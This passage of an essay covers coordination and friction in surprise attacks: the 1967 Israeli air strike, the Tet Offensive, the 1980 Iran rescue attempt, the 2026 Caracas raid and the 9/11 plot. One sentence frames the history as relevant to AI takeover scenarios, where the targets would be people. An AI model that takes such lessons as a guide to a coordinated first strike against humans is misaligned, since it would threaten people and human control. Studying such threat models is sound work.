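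There probably was such an order, but the corridor was not that safe. The CIA attributed most Israeli losses in the war to anti-aircraft guns, and Hammel describes heavy fire over the airfield at Luxor that hit one of the attacking bombers. Either the order did not reach every battery or some gunners ignored it once bombs were falling. The flight may have done as much harm by leaving the two commanders in the wrong place. Hammel says they lost radio contact with the base they were heading for just as the attack began. The CIA also found some evidence that air defence communications on the ground virtually broke down in the first few hours.

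A few days before the attack, Israeli feints had drawn 20 Egyptian fighters south to Hurghada, on the Red Sea. They took off when news of the attack arrived and flew north, where Israeli fighters shot down four. The rest were low on fuel, and every runway within reach was out of use. Most of them hit craters or other obstructions as they tried to land. The loss of the runways was a common-cause failure for the Egyptians, and it destroyed aircraft that the bombs had missed.

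The confusion spread to Egypt's allies. The IDF says that King Hussein of Jordan joined the war because of false reports of Egyptian success. According to Forces News, Israel then destroyed his air force of 28 aircraft in half an hour. The CIA thought the Israelis had relied on poor communications between the Arab states to give them time to finish with Egypt first. Israel's advantage in relative friction therefore came partly from planning and partly from luck, since its planners could not have arranged for Amer to be in the air.

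### How far the example carries

The strike had unusually convenient targets. The first wave hit about 11 fixed sites, and the CIA counted only 25 sites for the whole day. The average flight home took 20 minutes. In the AI takeover scenarios that this subject began with, the targets would be people, who move around and are spread across the world.

The morning's strike did not include the H-3 airfield in western Iraq. The IDF says commanders ordered an attack on it as soon as intelligence suggested that Iraq would join the war. During a second attack there, Iraqi fighters shot down three Israeli aircraft. The target was further away, the defenders had been warned, and the Israelis had less time to prepare, so it is hard to tell which of these factors mattered most.

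The fighting went on for five more days after Israel destroyed the Egyptian air force, and Israeli troops had to take Sinai, the West Bank and the Golan Heights on the ground. Kadish argues that two divisions won the decisive battles in Sinai with minimal air support, mostly from armed training jets attacking artillery. He disputes what he sees as an inflated view of the air force, but some of the people he quotes gave it more credit. Rabin, for example, said that air attacks had crippled the Egyptian army's movement and prevented two planned counterattacks.

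According to the CIA, US intelligence agencies had agreed before the war that Israel would need 24 to 48 hours to win control of the air without a surprise attack on the airfields. If they were right, the strike saved Israel a day or two and probably many casualties, but Israel would likely have won anyway. That makes Focus weaker evidence that a well-executed first blow can defeat a stronger opponent, because Israel was already the stronger side in the air despite having fewer aircraft.

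The damage was not permanent. The CIA noted that the Israelis had not tried to destroy repair shops or supply depots, because they expected a short war and had limited aims. Egypt could patch its runways and rebuild its air force about as fast as new aircraft arrived. A strike meant to prevent recovery permanently would have had to hit far more targets, of many more kinds.

Similar attacks by other countries have had mixed results. The National Interest's *How Israel's Air Force Really Won the Six-Day War* reports that Germany may have destroyed almost 4,000 Soviet aircraft in the first three days of its 1941 invasion while losing fewer than 80 of its own, but Germany still lost the war. Iraq followed Israel's model when it struck Iranian airfields at the start of its 1980 invasion, and the strike failed badly.

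Israel had trouble repeating its 1967 success. Dado Center Journal's *Editor's Preface* (2017), from an Israeli military research centre, summarises an argument by two retired officers, Ephraim Segoli and Rafi Rudnik, that the air force became fixated on opening strikes and neglected other ideas. Another contributor, Saul Bronfeld, partly blames the euphoria after 1967 for the failure to prepare for Soviet anti-aircraft missiles. Egypt had meanwhile greatly strengthened its air defences. On the second day of the 1973 war, Israel called off a carefully planned operation against Egypt's missile batteries after the first wave.

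## The Tet Offensive, 1968

North Vietnam tried to launch surprise attacks across South Vietnam at once, using fighters who travelled by foot, truck, bicycle and small boat. The United States had roughly half a million troops defending the South Vietnamese government. About 80,000 attackers took part, some of them North Vietnamese regulars and the others Viet Cong, the Communist fighters of the South. They were all supposed to strike on the same night, during the truce for Tet, the lunar new year, but units in the centre of the country attacked on 30 January 1968 and most of the rest on 31 January.

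### The plan and the order

According to *Staying the Course* (Villard, 2017), a US Army official history, General Van Tien Dung, who planned the offensive, wanted troops to enter most of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals, about a third of its district capitals and all six of its self-governing cities. The troops would attack headquarters, radio stations and airfields. Undercover agents would call people onto the streets, hit squads would kill senior officials, and local party committees would take power once the government stopped working. A second round of attacks would follow about three weeks later.

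Willbanks explains in *The Tet Offensive* that North Vietnam spent the last months of 1967 attacking remote border areas to draw the Americans away from the cities. On 21 January it began a heavy bombardment of Khe Sanh, a US Marine base near Laos. By the end of the month, more than half of the American combat battalions were in the far north of the country, so the diversion largely worked.

The Politburo, the ruling committee in Hanoi, did not fix the date until 14 January. It chose midnight between the first and second days of Tet, when it expected more than half of the South Vietnamese army to be on leave. To keep the secret, Dung would give his commanders only 72 hours' notice, and he sent the order by coded radio on the morning of 28 January.

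Within hours, his staff discovered that commanders disagreed about which night that was. Dung sent an urgent message saying he meant the night of 30–31 January. General Chu Huy Man, who commanded Military Region 5 (from just north of Da Nang down to Cam Ranh Bay), replied that he could not reach most of his units. They had switched off their radios to stop the Americans from locating them. Agreeing on a time in advance means no one has to send messages on the night, but changing it takes a message that reaches every unit.

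### The first night

Man's forces had further trouble once they attacked. At Tuy Hoa, on the coast, about 300 North Vietnamese soldiers waited in a rice field for a Viet Cong battalion that was supposed to take the government buildings. The battalion had run into an ambush and gone home, but nobody had told the North Vietnamese. After two hours their commander attacked anyway, then held a small foothold, hoping the battalion would still come. At least 189 of his men died.

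At Qui Nhon, South Vietnamese agents caught 11 members of the local Communist leadership on 29 January, along with two tapes announcing the liberation of the city. The attackers took the radio station as planned but had nothing to broadcast, because the tapes were in the province chief's headquarters. Da Nang was Man's most important target, but the North Vietnamese division meant to support the attack was not in position when it began and never got within striking distance of the city.

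Friction also affected the defenders. Police in Nha Trang learned from a captured agent that an attack was coming and wrote an urgent report. An official who didn't grasp its importance left it on his desk, and the report reached the American commander after the battle.

### What the defenders did with the extra day

The most useful preparation for the defence of Saigon, the capital, probably came three weeks before the attack. On 10 January General Frederick Weyand, who commanded American forces in the region around the city, warned that Communist regiments might have slipped past his troops on the border. General William Westmoreland, the overall American commander, let him pull 13 battalions back, which raised the number guarding the approaches to Saigon to 27.

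After the first attacks on 30 January, Westmoreland's intelligence chief, Phillip Davidson, told him to expect the same across the country by the next day, according to HistoryNet. The allies cancelled what remained of the ceasefire at 9.45 that morning, and at 11.25 all American units received orders to go on full alert. Units near Saigon moved to block the roads into the city and protect the large bases at Long Binh and Bien Hoa.

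According to Villard, the South Vietnamese high command telephoned regional commanders to recall nearly 400,000 soldiers from leave, though some did not hear in time or struggled to get back. Six battalions set night ambushes on the likely routes into the capital. The army also kept an airborne battalion at Tan Son Nhut, Saigon's air base, instead of flying it north. The only American ground unit in the city able to fight was a battalion of 1,300 military police. Few of them had seen combat and their commander had no plan for defending the city, so he doubled his patrols and put extra guards on likely targets.

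The value of all this varied from place to place. *Warning of the Tet Offensive*, a 1968 CIA briefing on behalf of a US interagency group, reports the air force's opinion that the alert saved Tan Son Nhut. But it also says 30 January was too late to bring South Vietnamese units back to full strength. The senior American adviser in the Mekong Delta, south of Saigon, said Westmoreland's alert was the only warning he received. Many people in Saigon thought the first attacks were just another diversion from Khe Sanh.

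Moïse, in *The myths of the Tet Offensive*, argues that the early attacks seriously reduced the chance of surprise on the second night. That is surely right, but the lost day may not have decided the outcome. The units that attacked early had a better chance of surprise and still failed to hold a single town. The attackers' longest success came at Hue, which they struck on the second night and fought over for more than three weeks. They had sent about 7,500 troops there, compared with just over a thousand for Nha Trang, Tuy Hoa and Qui Nhon combined, so numbers may have mattered more than the date.

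### Why there were two dates

One explanation is a late postponement. According to Citizendium's *Tet Offensive*, the journalist Don Oberdorfer speculated that the attack was originally set for 30 January and that the high command's order to delay it by a day never reached Region 5. History Today's *The Tide Turns in Vietnam* lends some support, reporting that Hanoi agreed in October 1967 to attack on 30 January. This conflicts with Villard's account of a decision on 14 January.

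The other main explanation is a calendar reform. DePastino, writing for an American veterans' organisation, points out that North Vietnam adopted a new lunar calendar by decree on 8 August 1967, replacing one based on Chinese time. A lunar month starts on the day of the new moon. The new moon for Tet in 1968 fell at 11.29 p.m. on 29 January by Hanoi's clocks, but in China, an hour ahead, it was already the 30th. Tet therefore began on 29 January in the North and on 30 January in the South, where most people kept to the old calendar. The midnight between the first and second days of Tet also came a day earlier in the North than in the South. DePastino thinks that Region 5 followed Hanoi's calendar and that the units further south followed the calendar used by the people around them.

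Villard also blames calendars, but the other way round. He says most southern commanders used a Western calendar issued by the South Vietnamese government, which led them to the earlier night. This is hard to reconcile with the South's own new year, which fell on the 30th and should have led them to the later night. DePastino's version better fits who attacked on which night, but Villard has better evidence about the messages because he draws on Man's memoir and a North Vietnamese staff history.

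Both explanations may be partly true. If Hanoi wrote the order using its own new calendar, the order originally meant the night of 29–30 January. Dung's staff may then have learned that many southern units would attack a day later and tried to move everyone to the later date, which Region 5 would have experienced as a postponement. But this is a guess, and it contradicts Villard's statement that Hanoi intended the later night all along.

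Some Vietnamese exiles suspect that Hanoi changed the calendar so that northerners could celebrate Tet before the fighting started, and DePastino says they may be right.

Neither explanation accounts for how such a basic mistake persisted until two days before the attack. The best-known answer is that the Communists sacrificed coordination to security. Writers usually quote this as the CIA's judgement, but the CIA briefing attributes it to Westmoreland and cites the early attacks as evidence for it. The briefing describes strict compartmentalisation, with each participant told only what they needed to know for their own part. Probably no Communist officer below regional command knew the full extent of the offensive, and attack orders went out only 24 to 72 hours beforehand.

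According to the CIA's *Communist Preparations for the Tet Offensive in Retrospect*, by December each level of command was reviewing the plans of the level below, which solved many problems. But the mismatch over the date was between regions, where such reviews were less likely to find it, and in December there was no date to check. If two regional staffs had compared calendars in mid-January, they would have noticed the mismatch almost at once, but secrecy made that conversation unlikely.

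### How many towns, and how simultaneous

The attacks were spread over more than two nights. This list is far from complete:

| Date | Some of the places attacked |
|---|---|
| 30 January | Da Nang, Qui Nhon, Nha Trang, Tuy Hoa, Pleiku, Kontum, Ban Me Thuot |
| 31 January | Saigon, Hue, Quang Tri, Can Tho, My Tho, Ben Tre |
| 1 February | Da Lat, Phu Cuong, Ba Ria, Cu Chi, Xuan Loc |
| 5 February | Go Cong, after mortar fire on 31 January |

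Sources disagree even about the first night. Willbanks counts six premature attacks on major towns, Citizendium seven and HistoryNet twelve. Willbanks dates the attack on Tuy Hoa to the second night. For the whole offensive, Vietnam War Commemoration's *Tet Offensive Begins* lists 36 provincial capitals and 64 district towns, while *Reconsidering the 1968 Tet Offensive*, an Australian Army journal article, lists 39 and 71. Estimates of the attacking force range from 70,000, in DocsTeach's *CIA analysis of the Tet Offensive*, to 84,000. The town counts probably differ partly because of whether mortar fire counts as an attack and when the counting stops, as at Go Cong.

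Sources disagree more sharply about how well the attacks were coordinated. Moïse writes of "gross failures of synchronization". But the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote in its *Evaluation of the Quality of U.S. Intelligence Bearing on the TET Offensive* (1968) that the attacks surprised most officials partly by their "generally good coordination". Both can be right, because Moïse is comparing the attacks with the plan, while the officials were comparing them with anything the Communists had managed before.

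### The uprising that did not happen

According to Willbanks, Dung's plan assumed that the South Vietnamese army would not fight after being hit hard, that the people would rise against their government if given the chance, and that both would turn on the Americans. None of this happened. The mistake about the people was the most damaging because later parts of the plan depended on an uprising.

There is good evidence that the attackers really expected a popular uprising. The CIA's *Situation Appraisal* (1968), a cable of 12 February, cites captured documents, prisoners' statements and the Communist administrations that stood ready to take over the major cities. The commandos who broke into the grounds of the US embassy had heard that hundreds of students would soon arrive for a sit-down strike, and they expected at least one battalion to relieve them. In Qui Nhon, Viet Cong soldiers went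 through the streets near the railway station shouting for residents to join them, but nobody seems to have done so.

Local Viet Cong units led the first attacks wherever possible, partly because southerners seemed more likely to win people over. Most of the larger, better-equipped units waited outside the cities to exploit the chaos. According to the CIA cable, the Communist leaders had to cancel that second stage when the population stayed passive and the allied forces hit back hard.

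The cable suggests three reasons for the mistake. Communist doctrine taught that city people would rise up when they had the chance. Junior officials sent up reports that fitted the doctrine, so the leaders could not base their decisions on reality. The leaders may also have wanted a major victory too badly to be careful, after two years without one. The cable partly blames the misleading reports on an "Oriental" habit of telling people what they want to hear, but this is a crude stereotype, since officials in most hierarchies have reasons to do the same.

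Vo Nguyen Giap, North Vietnam's defence minister, opposed the offensive as premature. Man wrote after the war that the plan "had no foundation in reality", and felt partly responsible because he had not said so at the time. Nobody could be certain how people would behave until the fighting reached their streets, but the CIA thought there had been clues, including high turnouts in South Vietnamese elections and the lack of response when the Viet Cong called for a general strike.

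The Communist leaders were slow to learn from the failure. On 21 February, their headquarters for the South still claimed that the enemy army and government were moving towards collapse, and ordered its forces to keep up the pressure. Moïse thinks such optimism turned a military defeat into a disaster.

The same mistake had helped the attackers achieve surprise. The Americans had captured documents that described a general uprising, but discounted them because they correctly believed an uprising would fail. Davidson later said that even if he had known exactly what was coming, he probably could not have persuaded anyone because it was so "preposterous."

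### Military defeat and political effect

The American command estimated that 45,000 people on the Communist side had died by the end of February. Davidson later said that 5,000 of them were civilians. About 35,000 of the dead belonged to the Communist forces, or roughly 14 per cent of their strength. Moïse doubts that the figures are too low, but he rejects the common claim that Tet destroyed the Viet Cong. More Americans died in combat in May than in February, and the Viet Cong did much of the fighting.

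The offensive had its political effect mostly because it contradicted what Americans had been told. In November 1967 Westmoreland had said in Washington that the enemy was losing and the end was coming into view. After weeks of televised fighting in the cities, President Lyndon Johnson announced on 31 March that he would limit the bombing of North Vietnam, seek negotiations and not stand for re-election. Even so, Moïse calculates that US aircraft dropped 47 per cent more bombs on Indochina in the year after Tet began than in the year before.

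This makes the offensive hard to judge. Tran Van Tra, who commanded the Communist forces in the South, listed breaking America's will among its aims, but he did so in an account published long after the war, when he knew the outcome. The plan relied mainly on crowds in South Vietnam, but its effect came largely through American voters. To shock those voters, the attacks had to be widespread and unexpected, but they did not all have to start on the same night.

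The military result also depended on the opponent. In its cable of 12 February, the CIA concluded that without American forces, the Viet Cong flag would probably have been flying over much of South Vietnam. The American military role ended in 1973, and North Vietnam's army conquered the South two years later.

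## The Iran hostage rescue of 1980 and the Caracas raid of 2026

In April 1980 the United States sent helicopters to rescue hostages from Tehran, but the operation collapsed at a refuelling stop in the desert before the rescuers had met any Iranian soldiers. In January 2026 US commandos flew into Caracas by helicopter, seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and were back over the sea within two and a half hours of landing. Both raids were far smaller than the Tet Offensive, which could continue after dozens of its attacks had failed, and each depended on a few aircraft arriving in working order.

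### Eight helicopters for Tehran

On 4 November 1979 Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran and took 63 Americans hostage. Rescuers would eventually have to bring out more than 50 people from at least two guarded sites, according to HeliOps' *History not repeating*. No American unit was ready for such a task so far from any friendly base, so Army Major General James Vaught had to build one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Desert One* describes him as a veteran of three wars with no experience of special operations or multi-service missions. Because the mission had to stay secret, he could not use an existing headquarters and assembled a staff from wherever he could find people.

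The plan, Operation Eagle Claw, needed two nights. On the first, eight navy helicopters would leave the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* and fly nearly 600 nautical miles, low and in the dark, to a strip of desert code-named Desert One. Transport aircraft would meet them there with fuel and the rescue force, which included the army's new commando unit, Delta Force. The helicopters would then take the rescuers to a hiding place, and the assault on the embassy would follow on the second night. The number of helicopters had gradually risen from four to eight as the rescue force grew. The mission could continue only if at least six were usable at Desert One, which left two spares.

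The helicopters took off on the evening of 24 April 1980. About two hours later, an indicator in helicopter 6 warned of a possible crack in a rotor blade. The crew landed, checked the blade, confirmed the warning and abandoned the aircraft. Another helicopter picked them up, leaving seven for the mission.

About an hour later, the formation flew into an unexpected cloud of suspended dust. The pilots came out of it and entered a second, denser cloud, where they lost sight of one another. Several flight and navigation instruments failed in helicopter 5. Its pilot decided he could not safely go on and turned back to the *Nimitz*, leaving six helicopters.

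Those six reached Desert One about 50 to 85 minutes late. Helicopter 2 had lost a hydraulic pump on the way, and its crew had kept going, hoping it could be repaired. Nobody had a spare pump, and there was no time to fit one and finish the next leg before daylight. That left five working helicopters, one fewer than the plan required.

Vaught asked his commanders at the site to confirm that five helicopters would not be enough. They did, and President Jimmy Carter agreed to call off the mission.

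Eight men died and five were injured during the withdrawal. A helicopter moving so that another could refuel for the flight home hit a transport aircraft carrying members of the rescue force, and both aircraft caught fire. Ammunition began to explode, and fragments hit several of the other helicopters. The survivors crowded into the remaining transports and flew out, leaving five helicopters behind, three with classified material still on board.

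The six-helicopter rule had worked as intended, stopping the operation before the rescuers could be stranded near Tehran with too few aircraft to carry everyone out. But leaving was also dangerous, and no one had rehearsed a withdrawal on that scale.

### What the Holloway review found

The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked six officers, led by Admiral James Holloway, a retired head of the navy, to examine the failure. In July 1980 the group reported on 23 issues, 11 of which it considered major. It did not think that any one of them had caused the failure, or that fixing them all would have guaranteed success. It considered the plan very risky but feasible, and thought the decision to attempt it was justified.

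Excessive secrecy was one of the 11, and it made many of the others worse. The planners had a good reason for it, since the captors could have moved or killed the hostages if warned. But the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, a US State Department summary of the report, records that Holloway's group thought secrecy had ruled out many useful precautions. The group believed better security planning would have allowed most of them without giving the operation away.

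Rehearsal was one example, as the units trained at widely separated sites and the whole force never practised the final plan together. Less than two weeks before the mission, two transports and four helicopters tested the procedure for Desert One. The real site was much more crowded, with so much engine noise that people could hardly hear one another or their radios. The commander there had no recognisable command post and nothing to identify him in the dark. Some helicopter pilots did not know who was giving them orders, and had to ask on whose authority they were being told to abandon their aircraft.

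The dust surprised the pilots, although the mission's weather team knew about suspended dust and the plan included a table showing how often it occurred in each month and place. Strict compartmentalisation kept the forecasters away from the helicopter crews, so an intelligence officer carried weather information between them. The pilots said nobody had told them about the dust.

No one had scouted the route ahead of the helicopters either. The group calculated that a scout transport aircraft would have met the dust about an hour before the helicopters did. Vaught could then have decided whether to wait for another night. Transports, which had much better navigation equipment, could also have led the helicopters. This had worked in 1970, when transports guided helicopters to the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam.

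A radio message that night might have kept Helicopter 5 on the mission. The helicopter turned back about 25 minutes before it would have reached clear air. Its pilot later said he would probably have carried on if he had known the weather at Desert One was good. The lead crew knew this but did not pass it on, because the helicopters were keeping strict radio silence. Radio silence had caused similar trouble over Normandy in 1944.

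Secrecy was the hardest question for Holloway's group, because the plan had not leaked in more than five months of preparation. Nobody can say how many more rehearsals, people or radio calls would have exposed it. But letting the forecasters and pilots talk directly would have carried very little risk, since both were already part of the operation.

The other major issues included slow, piecemeal help from the intelligence agencies, the lack of any independent panel to test the plan, and the choice of Desert One, which lay beside a road. Soon after the first aircraft landed, the Americans had to detain 44 people from a bus. They also set a fuel truck on fire, and its driver escaped in a pickup. The group could not find a better site, but it thought the planners had underestimated the risk.

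### Odom on the rivalry between services

The report was restrained in assigning blame. Odom, an army officer working for Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was much harsher in *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff*. He promised Brzezinski a candour that Holloway's group "could not afford".

Odom traces much of the confusion to the way the services worked together. A Marine colonel believed he was in charge of the helicopters, but nobody had formally appointed him or given him a staff. An air force general was a consultant on air operations, but nobody had settled how his role related to the colonel's. Another air force officer, who had managed the transport crews' training, learned just before the mission that he would command at Desert One. The navy provided the carrier but never named a commander for its part of the force. Odom says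 this was the navy's usual way of avoiding entanglement in joint organisations.

He also blamed rivalry between the services for preventing the creation of an effective joint task force in 1977. Such a force could have spared Vaught from starting with nothing. He thought the evidence justified forced resignations "at a very high level", but doubted that they would be wise at the time.

Odom had a stake in the report's findings, because he wanted a new military command for the Middle East and thought the same rivalries were blocking it. He did accept some blame, because he had encouraged Brzezinski to trust the plan after seeing too little of the rehearsals. Rivalry convincingly explains the muddled chain of command but has less to do with a leaking hydraulic system, although a proper air staff might have insisted on more helicopters.

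### Would two more helicopters have been enough?

According to Odom, the review used the helicopters' performance record to argue that the mission needed ten. The planners had also looked at 18 months of reliability records and judged eight an acceptable risk. The *Nimitz* had room for more helicopters, and Holloway's group found that crews were available.

A simple calculation shows why two extra helicopters could matter so much. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the real aircraft. Suppose each helicopter independently has a 75 per cent chance of being usable at Desert One. If n helicopters set out, the chance that exactly k are usable is

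C(n, k) × 0.75^k × 0.25^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k helicopters from n. With eight, the chance is about 31 per cent for exactly six, 27 per cent for seven and 10 per cent for all eight. The chance of having at least six is therefore about 68 per cent. With ten helicopters it rises to about 92 per cent, which cuts the risk of failure from roughly one in three to one in 13.

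The word "independently" does a lot of work here. A leaking pump in one helicopter has no effect on the next, but a dust cloud can affect every helicopter on the route. To see how much this matters, suppose that three nights in four are clear, and each helicopter then has a 90 per cent chance of being usable. On the fourth night there is dust, and the chance falls to 30 per cent. Averaged over all nights, each helicopter still has a 75 per cent chance, but the value of the spares changes completely:

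| Chance that at least six are usable | Eight helicopters | Ten helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 68% | 92% |
| Dust affects all of them one night in four | 72% | 76% |

Eight helicopters do slightly better than before because the failures now cluster on bad nights, but adding two more raises the chance of getting six through by only about four percentage points instead of 24. On a dusty night, even ten helicopters would get six through only about one time in 20. Spare helicopters are a poor defence against this kind of common-cause failure, just as spare computers are if they all receive the same faulty software update. Scouting the route and waiting for a clear night would help far more.

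Eagle Claw suffered both independent failures and a shared one. The pump failure and the rotor blade warning were unrelated mechanical problems. The dust contributed to the loss of helicopter 5 and delayed all the others. Holloway's group concluded that either one more helicopter or clear air would have given the mission the six helicopters it needed.

But the group also warned that even with six usable helicopters, the late start could have endangered the next stage and led to a worse outcome. Extra helicopters would have flown through the same dust and probably arrived late too.

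Failures can also be connected because crews lack the same information. By the time of the review, engineers had inspected 210 rotor blades from this type of helicopter, 43 of them because of the warning that helicopter 6 received, and had found no cracks. The crew followed normal procedure when they abandoned the aircraft, but they might have judged the risk differently if they had known those figures. Any other crew that saw the same warning would have been equally uninformed.

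### The raid on Caracas

The American government called the raid of 3 January 2026 Operation Absolute Resolve and presented it as the arrest of a man facing charges in New York. At a press conference that day, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that more than 150 aircraft, including bombers, fighters, helicopters and drones, had taken off from 20 bases on land and sea (Senate Democrats, *TRANSCRIPT*, 2026).

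Preparations had lasted for months. *Inside 'Operation Absolute Resolve,' the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Boston Globe, reports that the CIA had a team in Venezuela from August and a source close enough to Maduro to follow his movements. The Americans built a replica in Kentucky of Maduro's compound, where Delta Force practised repeatedly, according to The Washington Times (2026). President Donald Trump told Fox News that the replica was identical, including the steel, according to Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026).

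The force was ready in early December but waited another month to go. Caine said it was waiting for the right conditions, including a low risk to civilians and a good chance of surprise. High winds and heavy cloud over Caracas then delayed the raid further. "We waited four days," Trump said (Fortune, 2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called it a "trigger based mission", meaning that it would go ahead only on a night when the conditions were met.

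Trump gave the order at 11.46 p.m. Caracas time on 2 January. The helicopters crossed the sea at about 100 feet while other aircraft attacked Venezuela's air defences. Part of the capital lost power, which people briefed on the operation attributed to a cyberattack. The helicopters reached the compound at 2.01 a.m. Maduro got to the door of a steel-reinforced room but could not close it in time. By 4.29 a.m. he and his wife, Cilia Flores, were over the sea on their way to an American warship.

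Trump called the operation "perfectly executed", but the Irish Times' *Details emerge of how ‘perfectly executed’ Maduro raid nearly went wrong* (2026), another New York Times reprint, reports that gunfire hit the first helicopter, a large twin-rotor Chinook. Its pilot, who had also planned the mission and was leading the flight, was badly wounded in the leg. With his co-pilot's help, he delivered the commandos and got the damaged aircraft back to the ship.

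The army later identified him as Chief Warrant Officer Eric Slover, and Trump gave him the Medal of Honor in February. The citation, published by the National Medal of Honor Museum, says machine guns opened fire at close range as he touched down and 15 rounds entered the cockpit, four of which struck his leg. The newspaper had earlier reported three hits. According to Navy Times' *Army helicopter pilot wounded during Maduro raid receives Medal of Honor* (2026), Trump said at the ceremony that the success of the entire mission had "hinged on" Slover's ability to withstand the pain, which is hard to reconcile with perfect execution.

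It is also unclear how much of a surprise the raid was. Caine said the force had kept complete surprise as it crossed the last high ground before the city. Trump said at the same press conference that the defenders were in a "ready position" and knew the Americans were coming. Both could be true if the Venezuelans expected an attack but did not know when. The United States had gathered about a dozen ships and more than 15,000 personnel in the region since August, so it could hardly have hidden that some action was likely.

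No Americans died, and every aircraft returned. Seven service members were injured, and a Pentagon official told CBS News a few days later that two were still recovering.

The other side's losses were much heavier and took longer to establish. Venezuela's interior ministry announced 100 deaths on 7 January. The defence ministry lowered the total to 83 in mid-January, according to Vanguard's *US strike against Maduro killed 47 Venezuelan soldiers* (2026). The dead included 47 Venezuelan soldiers and 32 Cubans, some of whom had been guarding Maduro, and more than 112 people were injured. Venezuela's attorney general said civilians were among the dead and promised to investigate what he called a war crime, as OPB's *At least 24 Venezuelan security officers killed in US operation* (2026) reports. An apartment building outside the capital was damaged. The interior minister said Flores had injured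 her head and Maduro his leg, according to The Jerusalem Post.

### Which faults were gone, and what was simply easier

Both operations took roughly five months to prepare and depended heavily on weather and a few helicopters. HeliOps' *Operation Absolute Resolve* therefore slightly overstates the contrast when it says that they "could not be more different" in planning, training and execution. But in 1980 Vaught spent much of the preparation time creating an organisation and finding suitable crews, and he had to replace nine helicopter pilots in December, partway through training. The planners in 2026 could start with units that already did this kind of work.

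The clearest improvement between the two raids is probably the use of permanent, specialist units. Holloway's group recommended a permanent joint task force and pointed out the value of making one helicopter unit responsible for such missions. The Department of War's *Failed Iran Hostage Rescue Continues to Teach Lessons 45 Years Later* lists the need for a US Special Operations Command and better joint training among the lessons of Eagle Claw. In Caracas, a specialist army regiment flew the commandos. Modern War Institute's *Eight Military Takeaways from the Maduro Raid* adds that the wars after 2001 had greatly improved America's elite units.

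The replica let the commandos practise the part of the operation where seconds mattered most, although it is unclear from public accounts whether all the aircraft ever rehearsed together. Information also moved more freely. Caine said intelligence teams sent live updates to the troops on the ground, whereas in 1980 one helicopter crew could not tell another that the sky ahead was clear.

Waiting for good weather in 2026 corrected a fault of the 1980 mission, but it was also possible partly because the planners had more time. Vaught's planners had intended to fly only in good visibility, but they relied on a forecast and could not wait indefinitely. The helicopters needed eight hours of darkness plus an hour's margin, and by 1 May the night would last only nine hours and 16 minutes. Rising temperatures would also soon reduce how much each helicopter could lift. The planners still had a few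 days to spare, and could have used them if a scout had reported the dust.

Several other conditions were easier in 2026 whatever the quality of the planning:

| | Tehran, 1980 | Caracas, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People to bring out | More than 50 hostages | Maduro and his wife |
| Targets for the ground force | At least two guarded sites | One compound |
| Planned length inside the country | Two nights, with a day in hiding | Part of one night |
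| Refuelling on the ground on the way in | Necessary | None reported |
| Size of the force | Small, to avoid detection | More than 150 aircraft |

Caracas is close to the sea, so the raid did not need a refueling stop like Desert One, where Eagle Claw failed and where it was unclear who was in command.

The Tehran rescue also depended more on surprise. A few minutes' warning could have got the hostages killed, so the Americans could not begin by bombing air defences or cutting the power. In Caracas they could do both, which cleared the way for the helicopters and added to the defenders' friction. Trump said the soldiers could have blown the door open in about 47 seconds if Maduro had locked himself in his steel room. The planners still kept the timing secret, even from Congress, but they did not have to keep the force small.

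The Caracas raid was harder in one respect, because its helicopters had to land under fire, while Eagle Claw ended before its plan was tested against armed resistance.

It is less certain that the Americans had fixed the shortage of spare helicopters. The total of 150 aircraft does not show how many helicopters the raid could have lost, and Caine said that the failure of one component would have endangered the whole mission. But the Americans had more backup than in 1980. Rescue teams and reaction forces stood ready outside the country, and Trump said he had prepared a second, much larger attack and had expected to need it.

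The results may also exaggerate the difference between the two plans, because each raid happened only once. Under the illustrative figures, which assume that helicopters fail independently, Eagle Claw would have had enough helicopters at Desert One about two times in three. In Caracas, a few more bullets in the cockpit might have brought down the leading Chinook. The Irish Times reports that the loss of a helicopter in Mogadishu in 1993 led to a battle in which 18 American soldiers died. But it also reports that in the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan, the commandos completed the mission even though a helicopter clipped a wall and crashed.

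## The attacks of 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, 19 members of al Qaeda, the Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four American airliners. They crashed two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. The fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died.

Excessive secrecy had damaged the 1980 hostage rescue, but the US government could have relaxed it without revealing much. The 9/11 hijackers, a small group living inside the country they meant to attack, had far less choice about secrecy. The 9/11 Commission's *Outline of the 9/11 Plot*, published in June 2004 by staff of the official US inquiry, describes practical difficulties, quarrels and dissent among al Qaeda's leaders, and a plan flexible enough to survive them. It rejects the idea, encouraged by the terrible results, that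 a fixed plan had gone almost perfectly.

Much of the evidence comes from captured plotters. The 9/11 Commission's *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland* (2004), a chapter of its final report, explains that the commissioners could submit questions but not meet the prisoners or their interrogators. The CIA had waterboarded the most important witness, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed. The commissioners checked what they could against documents and other people's statements, but some of the account depends on his word.

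### A plan that kept shrinking

Mohammed, who conceived and managed the attack, had seen an ambitious plan fail before. In 1994 he and his nephew Ramzi Yousef began planning to bomb 12 airliners over the Pacific within two days. The Philippine authorities discovered Yousef's workshop in Manila in January 1995, which ended the whole plot.

Mohammed's first plan for the 11 September attacks used ten aircraft. Nine would hit targets on both coasts of the United States. Mohammed would land the tenth himself, kill the men on board and make a speech attacking American foreign policy. The 9/11 Commission calls this theatre, with Mohammed as "the self-cast star". Mohammed said al Qaeda's leaders were lukewarm about the plan because it was large and complicated. In the spring of 1999 bin Laden agreed to support a version without the speech.

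Bin Laden supplied four men. Two were Saudis who already had American visas. The other two were Yemenis, who found visas much harder to get because American officials tended to suspect young Yemenis of wanting to stay and work illegally. Mohammed therefore split the operation in two. The Saudis would take part in the United States, while the Yemenis would attack American airliners in East Asia. All the aircraft were to crash or explode at about the same time to increase the shock.

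In April or May 2000, bin Laden cancelled the Asian half of the plot. According to the plotters, he thought it would be too difficult to synchronise hijackings on opposite sides of the world. A shortage of volunteers does not seem to have been the reason, since the two Yemenis were still willing.

### The people who dropped out

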